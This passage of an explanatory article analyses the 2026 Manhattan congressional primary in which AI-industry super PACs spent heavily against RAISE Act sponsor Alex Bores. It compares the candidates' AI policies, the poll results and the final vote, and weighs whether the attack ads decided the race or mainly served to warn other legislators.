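Schlossberg had a stronger case when he denied that AI companies oppose all regulation, a claim Bores often implied, since both Anthropic and Leading the Future have accepted some rules. Schlossberg concluded that voters should distrust both sides' money, and he also criticized Lasher for "being bankrolled by a single billionaire."

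He said his campaign took no money from corporate PACs, super PACs or billionaires, according to The Fordham Observer's *Going Green*. The super PAC part of that pledge made no difference, because super PACs can't give to candidates. But no large outside group was advertising for him, so he could criticize both rivals without the problem Lasher had.

### Conway and the others

George Conway took little part in the argument. He agreed that Congress should do more about jobs lost to AI and suggested taxing companies that replace workers with it. He called the other candidates' policies "great" but said none of them would matter until Trump was out of office. He described the first debate as "a triangular firing squad" and said, "I think that's a shame". He told reporters afterward that a lot of it was "weird and beside the point".

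Of Bores's rivals, Conway came closest to defending him, but he was objecting to the infighting, not the ads. Lasher's "that's bad" was the only direct criticism of the network's spending in the reported exchanges, and he used it to introduce an attack on Bores. Neither man corrected anything Think Big had told voters. They had no obligation to help an opponent, but Lasher knew enough about the act to rebut some of the claims about it.

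Nina Schwalbe, a public health expert who joined the second debate, seemed tired of both sides. "I just wish you guys would stop spending money on those mailers," she told Lasher and Bores. Many of the mailers came from outside groups that neither man could legally control. Christopher Diep, Laura Dunn and Patrick Timmins, the remaining candidates listed in Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg* (2026), took part in neither debate.

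### How their positions compared

The table combines what the candidates said in the debates and interviews with Bores's published plans.

| | RAISE Act | Jobs | Data centers | Other AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bores | Main Assembly sponsor | Tax on AI use; public stakes in AI companies; an "AI dividend" | Faster connection for those that use renewable power and pay for the grid | National RAISE Act with independent testing |
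| Lasher | Co-sponsor | Federal jobs guarantee for first-time workers, not specific to AI | National moratorium on construction | Similar to Bores, according to Walsh |
| Schlossberg | Too weak | Ownership for workers who train the AI that replaces them | Must supply their own renewable energy | Rules for algorithms and paid social media posts |
| Conway | No reported position | Tax on companies that replace workers with AI | More green energy in general | None reported |

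The four leading candidates all supported regulating the AI industry, and Lasher and Schlossberg competed with Bores to sound tougher on it. Bores had by far the most detailed program, and AI was much more important to his campaign than to anyone else's.

### Was Bores an outlier?

Josh Vlasto had called Bores an outlier from a bipartisan consensus on AI. In February he added that Bores's "ideological agenda threatens American competitiveness", according to NBC News Clone. The views of four Manhattan Democrats can't show what the whole country thinks, and Bores's plan for public stakes in AI companies was unusual. But it was milder than Senator Bernie Sanders's idea that the government should buy half of the AI companies.

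Lasher was further from the national consensus on data centers than Bores was. Most lawmakers of both parties had rejected a moratorium, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal pause until national safeguards were in place, but PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* gave it little chance of passing either chamber. The idea was more popular in Albany, where both houses passed a one-year moratorium on AI data centers, according to *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium* by the environmental law group Earthjustice.

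The network's argument about China also applies better to a moratorium than to the RAISE Act. Companies need data centers to train and run their models, so a national halt would directly limit how much AI the United States could build. The act did not limit anyone's computing power. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, agreed with a Trump cabinet member that a moratorium would be a "surrender flag" to China. If Leading the Future chose its targets by how much their policies would slow the industry, it had good reason to oppose Lasher.

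The network's stated mission would have covered Lasher too. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the network as saying it will oppose policies that stifle innovation or help China overtake the United States in AI, "and those who support that agenda". Vlasto's later distinction between the original act and the negotiated one doesn't explain why the network treated Lasher and Bores differently, because Lasher had co-sponsored the original bill, which contained the release ban.

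Neither Vlasto nor his partner Zac Moffatt seems to have explained publicly why they spared him. When The New Republic asked about the heavy spending on Bores, the network blamed Anthropic's spending, which came after its own. After the primary, Vlasto told Axios only that the network would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Lasher promised on election night that he would not take his cues from "either of you" on "our kids, our jobs, our environment". Rogelberg reported that Lasher also pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

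Adam Kovacevich thinks the network was warning politicians who lead a push for regulation. That would make Bores the natural target, because he led this push and Lasher only joined it. Molly White told Michigan Public that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on federal AI law, so the super PACs were mainly sending a message to other candidates. If she is right, they had no need to target Lasher as well.

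Think Big also had a practical reason not to attack Lasher. The primary had no run-off, so the group only needed someone to finish ahead of Bores, and Lasher was the most likely to do it. Jobs and Democracy's spokesperson told The New Republic that a two-way race between "the author of the RAISE Act and a cosponsor" proved the network's plan had backfired. That conclusion assumes the network wanted to keep every supporter of the act out of Congress, but it had spent money against only Bores.

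## Did the advertising hurt Bores or help him?

Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 4,303 votes. In the final count, Lasher had 41,940 votes (38.9 percent) and Bores had 37,637 (34.9 percent). Jack Schlossberg followed with 11,719 (10.9 percent), Nina Schwalbe with 7,819 (7.2 percent) and George Conway with 6,588 (6.1 percent), and three other candidates shared about 2 percent. Many things could have decided a race that close, so the margin alone doesn't show that the ads did.

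### What the polls recorded

Groups with a stake in the race paid for several of the polls. Leading the Future commissioned a poll from Schoen Cooperman Research, according to West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress* (2026). Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores, sponsored Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026), according to *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress*. Conway's campaign paid for GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026).

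Other sponsors had no obvious favorite. The Grand Penn Community Alliance, which also wanted voters' views on rebuilding Penn Station, sponsored Honan's *Polling Results* (2026). The television station PIX11 sponsored Emerson College Polling's *New York City 2026 Congressional Polling* (2026). AARP (2026), which represents older Americans, surveyed Democrats aged 50 and over. Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) is useful because the firm polled the race again two months later.

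| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Sponsor, where known | Sample | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 February | Schoen Cooperman | Probably Leading the Future | 300 | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% | 33% |
| 22–25 February | Schoen Cooperman | Leading the Future | 300 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% | 36% |
| 26–27 February | Public Policy Polling | Dream NYC | 608 | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | 30% |
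| 25 February–2 March | GQR | Conway's campaign | 500 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% | 33% |
| 9–13 March | Hart Research Associates | – | 404 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% | 28% |
| 16–22 April | Honan | Grand Penn Community Alliance | 300 | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% | 23% |
| 6–9 May | Hart | – | 400 | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% | 28% |
| 12–14 May | GQR | – | 500 | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% | Up to 20% |
| 11–15 May | Tavern Research | – | 910 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 9% | 28% |
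| 16–17 May | Emerson College Polling | PIX11 | 425 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
| 27 May–1 June | AARP, ages 50 and over | AARP | 416 | 21% | 32% | 9% | 13% | 21% |
| 23 June | Final count | – | 107,890 votes | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% | 6.1% | – |

Three surveys from about the end of February put Bores at 11, 11 and 20 percent. His opponents had paid for the two with the lower figures and his supporters for the third, and each side cited its own. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* quotes Brad Carson of Public First as saying that Leading the Future had spent nearly $2 million smearing Bores "and the result is that he's leading the primary". Bores's lead was one point in a survey of 608 people, far too small to show that he was ahead. Leading the Future's poll put him third.

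Comparing two polls by the same firm is safer. Between March and May, Bores rose 2 points and Lasher rose 6 in Hart's polls. In GQR's polls, Bores rose 15 points and Lasher rose 12, though GQR may have treated undecided voters differently the second time. Apart from GQR's, every poll from 26 February to mid-May put Bores between 19 and 21 percent, while Think Big was attacking him and other groups were advertising for him.

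### Did the attacks make him a contender?

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the pro-regulation group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He said the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat."

Calvin was right about the few thousand votes. The starting point he gave for Bores is harder to check because the earliest published polls date from February 2026, almost three months after the network named Bores as its target and after its first two attack ads. Schoen Cooperman found Bores at 9 percent that month, his only single-digit figure in the table. Bores may well have had less support in November, since few people outside his Assembly district would have known him.

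A bigger problem with the argument is that Lasher also rose steeply, though no AI super PAC had attacked him and he had no backlash to benefit from. He was at 8 percent in the same February poll and 6 percent in the next one, and he finished with 38.9 percent. Both men were little-known legislators running against Schlossberg, a Kennedy, and whoever emerged as the serious alternatives to him was going to rise steeply by June. Bores's rise therefore doesn't show that the attacks helped him.

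Bores was also a serious candidate before the ads began. He raised $1.2 million on his first day in October, and City & State reported that he led the field in fundraising at the end of the year, with more than $2.2 million. Money did not guarantee support, though. Conway raised $6.6 million by early June, more than anyone else in the race, but won only 6 percent of the vote.

The better evidence that the network helped Bores is the publicity and money its attacks attracted. National outlets rarely interview a state legislator running for Congress at length, but they did so with Bores because AI investors were trying to defeat him. One supporter, who had expected him to say little about AI during the campaign, raised his estimate of Bores's chances from 20 percent in October to 30 percent in April. He thought the favorable coverage had helped Bores more than the ads had hurt him. Prediction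 markets in April also gave Bores about a 30 percent chance, compared with 45 percent for Lasher.

Much of the advertising for Bores was also a response to Leading the Future. Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, launched Public First in mid-November to oppose the network. Chris Larsen and Anthropic said they were responding to the other side. A spokesman later told CNBC that Anthropic's gift was restricted to educating the public about AI policy and was not for political purposes, so it is a less direct example.

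Whether the advertising hurt Bores depends on the comparison. If Think Big had not advertised and Bores's supporters had still spent their $21 million, he would probably have done better, perhaps well enough to win. If Leading the Future had never existed, he would have had far less outside support and much less national attention, while Lasher would still have had Michael Bloomberg's money. Bores could easily have finished further behind in that race.

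Nu Wexler, a communications consultant who has worked for Google, Facebook and Twitter, said in March in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* that being named as a target had helped Bores stand out from the other candidates. But he said it would be a net negative if the network bought $2 million of ads against Bores "and he loses the primary." The network bought about four times that much and Bores lost, though this doesn't prove that the ads caused his loss.

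### Did they cost him votes?

The most direct evidence of harm comes from a poll that Bores's supporters paid for. When Public Policy Polling surveyed the district in late February, Think Big had been attacking Bores for more than two months, and groups supporting him had only just begun to advertise. Among voters who had recently seen or heard anything about him, 56 percent said it was mostly negative and 9 percent mostly positive. Bores and Lasher each had a favorable rating of 25 percent, but 19 percent of voters had an unfavorable opinion of Bores, compared with 9 percent for Lasher.

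This finding is somewhat credible because Dream NYC had no interest in making Bores, its own candidate, look unpopular, although it could have used the finding to persuade donors that he needed help. Bores was still level with Lasher in the same poll. Many people had heard bad things about him but had not decided to vote for someone else.

Views of Bores differed greatly by age. Among voters over 65, 15 percent viewed him favorably and 26 percent unfavorably, compared with 40 percent and 10 percent among those aged 18 to 45. The ICE ad could explain the difference, since older people watch more television. But older Democrats may also have preferred a candidate closer to the party establishment, or disliked something else about him.

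Hart's March survey suggests the damage was smaller. Bores had 19 percent overall but 38 percent among voters familiar with all four leading candidates, ahead of Lasher's 24 percent. If the attacks had badly hurt him, he should have done poorly with these voters. But they were following the race unusually closely, and had probably read about Bores as well as seeing the ads.

A better study would have interviewed the same voters before and after they saw an ad, or compared them with similar voters who didn't see it. That comparison is hard to make for television ads because the whole district is in one media market. Think Big could have tested its mailers by withholding them from a random group of voters, then polling that group and the recipients. If it did, it has not published the results.

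### How many votes the ads had to move

The final count at least shows how large an effect the advertising needed to have to decide the race. If 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen Bores instead, Bores would have won by 39,789 votes to 39,788. Those voters were 2 percent of everyone who voted, or about one in 20 of Lasher's voters.

The number is higher if the ads led Bores supporters to stay home or vote for Schlossberg instead. Each of those voters would have lowered his total by one without raising Lasher's, so Bores would have needed 4,304 of them back.

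Political scientists have usually found that single ads have smaller effects than this. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign in randomized experiments with about 34,000 people. Seeing an ad changed voting intentions by about 0.7 of a percentage point on average, too little to distinguish confidently from zero, and the effects were about as small in the primaries as in the general election. If Think Big's ads had moved 0.7 percent of the voters in this district directly from Bores to Lasher, that would have been about 755 people, roughly a third of the number needed.

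That comparison probably understates what a whole campaign could do in Manhattan. Voters there saw the attacks repeatedly, in mail and texts as well as on television. In February, 56 percent of them had no opinion of Bores, whereas most people in 2016 already had an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed field experiments in 2018 and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of about zero in general elections. They saw more signs of persuasion in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels.

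The effects of ads also wear off. In a 2006 experiment in Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly varied when and how heavily the governor's television ads ran. The ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but most of the effect disappeared within a week or so. This suggests that the January ICE ad by itself would have had little effect on the June vote. But Think Big was still advertising in June, and roughly half its spending against Bores came in the last three weeks.

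Estimates based on cost are even less reliable, because the price of an extra vote must have risen steeply as each side bought more ads. The supporter who had urged others to donate recognized this himself. He estimated in the spring that $3,500 would win Bores about five votes, or $700 a vote. At that price, Think Big's $8.16 million would have been worth more than 11,000 votes, well over twice the margin. But the $21 million spent by the groups supporting Bores would then have been worth 30,000 votes, or four-fifths of his total, which isn't credible.

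Attack ads could have decided a race this close, but only by overcoming heavier advertising from the other side and having a larger effect than researchers usually find for a single ad.

### Did the two sides cancel out, or did something else decide it?

Most of the two AI networks' spending on Bores came in June, after Emerson's poll of 16 and 17 May. Lasher led that poll by 2 points, with 32 percent undecided, and won by 4. Despite the advertising, his lead changed by less than the poll's margin of error. His share rose by 17 points between the poll and the vote and Bores's rose by 15, so undecided voters and those who abandoned other candidates seem to have split fairly evenly between them.

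This is equally consistent with the ads canceling out and with hardly any of them working. Telling these apart would require polls from before and after a period when only one side was advertising. From December to mid-February, Think Big ran nearly all the ads on the air, but there is no published poll from before that period, and the first one came near its end.

Lasher's endorsements could also explain his lead. Ballotpedia dates Jerry Nadler's endorsement to 9 February, the last day of Schoen Cooperman's first survey. Two weeks later the same firm had Lasher at 6 percent, down from 8, so its polls show no immediate benefit. But endorsements may matter more once voters start paying attention, and Governor Hochul and Bloomberg also backed him. By late April, Honan had him at 28 percent, his best figure in any poll of the whole electorate.

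Geography may also explain Bores's loss. City & State began its election-night report by listing the West Side, Bloomberg, OpenAI and Lasher among the winners. Lasher comfortably won the Upper West Side, which he represents in Albany and which had been Nadler's base. Nadler had relied on that base in 2022 to beat Carolyn Maloney, the East Side's congresswoman, after redistricting put them in the same district. Bores did best in younger areas farther south, including Kips Bay, Midtown and Hudson Yards.

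Lasher won many Upper East Side precincts that people had expected to go to Bores, the local candidate. Something besides geography influenced voters there, who should have known Bores best, and the attack ads could have been part of it. But the neighborhood has many older residents, and Lasher led by 11 points among Democrats aged 50 and over in AARP's poll. Precinct results can't show whether these voters turned away from Bores because of ICE or preferred Lasher because of Nadler and Bloomberg.

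AARP's survey also suggests that AI was not the main concern of many older voters. When asked which issue mattered most to their vote, 49 percent chose threats to democracy, a priority that all the leading candidates shared. AI wasn't among the options, so the poll doesn't show how many would have picked it.

Think Big's ads probably turned some voters against Bores, and the reaction to them probably brought him others. Lasher's strong endorsements, loyal base and support from a billionaire are enough to explain his four-point win without the attacks, but Bores might have won if nobody had attacked him.

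### Was the real target other politicians?

Adam Billen, Encode AI's vice president of public policy, told Politico Magazine in March that "Leading the Future's goal is not actually to kill Alex's race." He said the December ad about the RAISE Act showed other politicians what would get them into trouble, and the ICE ad showed how bad that trouble would be.

His model was Fairshake's 2024 campaign. The cryptocurrency network opposed Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost after 32 years in Congress. Billen said the industry had "kind of scared all Democrats into submission". CNBC notes that Congress later passed a major stablecoin bill, though lawmakers could have had other reasons to vote for it.

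If Billen is right, it hardly matters whether the ads changed any votes. Other politicians only have to see that Bores regulated AI, that the network attacked him and that he lost. An anonymous person familiar with AI groups' election spending described the plan to the magazine as "Defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory." A loss was likely from the start, since most candidates in a crowded primary lose.

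The network described its purpose differently. Vlasto said that it runs whatever campaign will be most effective in a race it enters, which sounds like trying to win. But he also said that the network released its ad for Chris Gober, the Texas Republican, at the same time as its first ad against Bores to provide a "contrast" with Bores's policy. Few voters in Manhattan would have seen an ad for a congressional candidate near Austin. The people who could notice the contrast were politicians, consultants and reporters. Vlasto's explanation shows that he had an audience beyond the district in mind, though he did not admit that the network wanted to frighten anyone.

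Some politicians did take it as a warning. Monique Priestley, a Democratic state representative in Vermont who was running for the state Senate, belongs to a group of about 20 legislators around the country who work on technology and keep in regular contact. "It's terrifying," she told the magazine. "We're all pretty nervous." But she didn't describe any decision to drop a bill, and she said the attention to any one of them had made the others more willing to help.

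Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, won his state Senate primary the day Bores lost. The White House had pressed him to abandon a bill on AI transparency. According to Axios, he made criticism of AI super PACs and tech oligarchs part of his campaign and said he would keep working on AI policy. His win shows that a Republican could defy the industry's allies and still win a primary, but the pressure Axios describes came from the Trump administration, and he faced nothing like Think Big's $8 million.

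Within days of Bores's defeat, Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, went much further than Bores had. He proposed that the public elect or appoint a majority of the board members of leading AI companies, and that a new agency evaluate models before release. Asked about retaliation, he replied, "What's another hundred-million-dollar super PAC, I guess?", according to The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s*. El-Sayed was already campaigning against the influence of super PACs, so a fight with another one suited his message. A cautious legislator from a marginal district might have chosen differently.

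These cases don't show whether the attacks deterred other legislators, because the politicians who talk to reporters about defying a super PAC are the ones it failed to deter. A legislator who was deterred would quietly hold back a bill, or agree to weaken it, and give some other reason. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare what legislators planned before November 2025 with what they introduced afterward. They would also have to account for other AI developments in 2026, when growing concern about powerful models gave politicians more reason to act. Carson told CNBC in July that he was seeing more AI bills and more discussion of them, which is evidence against a general retreat but doesn't show what would have happened without the attacks.

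Bores thought the cryptocurrency comparison would fail because ordinary people care about AI in a way they never cared about crypto. *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey from early 2026 in which 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But public opinion alone may not sway legislators. The same article compares AI with gun control, where a majority of Americans want stricter laws and Congress rarely acts. A well-funded group can still influence legislators if its threat matters more to their careers than a popular view that few people vote on.

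### The network after the primary

Leading the Future was quiet about Bores's defeat, which was odd if it wanted to use the loss as a warning. Vlasto's comment to Axios about "strong and smart guardrails" did not mention Bores. Calvin found it remarkable that the group did not celebrate. "I think they know they were not responsible for it," he said.

Another possible explanation for Vlasto not claiming credit is that the winner had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on data centers, which made the victory awkward to celebrate. Celebrating openly might also have confirmed what Bores had been telling voters about the network. Journalists credited the network anyway. NOTUS described the result as one of its first victories in a competitive election, and The New Republic wrote that an AI super PAC had spent millions "to ensure" that Bores wouldn't reach Congress.

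The network's opponents also liked the word "guardrails". In November 2025, Vlasto and his partner, Zac Moffatt, had talked mostly about bureaucracy, lost jobs and China. By the week of the primary, their spokesperson was promising a "transparent" national framework that served workers and families. The tone did change, but only somewhat. The December ad had already called for "one smart national policy", and the network still wanted a single federal framework.

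By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by the network that opposed Bores had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost, according to CNBC. Public First had an almost identical record, with Bores the only candidate it supported to lose in 11 races. Advertising can't explain both records, at least not in the races where the two networks were on opposite sides. More likely, both mostly chose candidates who were already likely to win. Bores was an exception for both, which is why people read so much into his defeat.

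### Who Decides

Bores stayed in AI politics. On 15 September he and Anna Myers, his former chief of staff, launched Who Decides, a nonprofit meant to help Democrats agree on what they want from AI policy. Gioino reports that the group had already raised $10 million, nearly three times what his congressional campaign had raised by early June, and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027.

The group will work in 11 battleground states through organizations already active there. Bores told Gioino that he wanted to bring together advocacy groups Democrats already trust and help them develop their own agendas, with "a shared floor" of goals they all support. He had seen a version of this in Albany, where 55 organizations with different concerns, from frontier models to chatbots in schools, supported the RAISE Act. He did not expect to match Leading the Future's spending, though he said he wished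 he could.

He also said that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary, and 16 members of Congress in the week before the launch. If so, losing to an AI super PAC had not made ambitious politicians avoid him. But Bores linked the calls from Congress to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic the week before, not to his campaign. Everyone who had contacted him so far was a Democrat.
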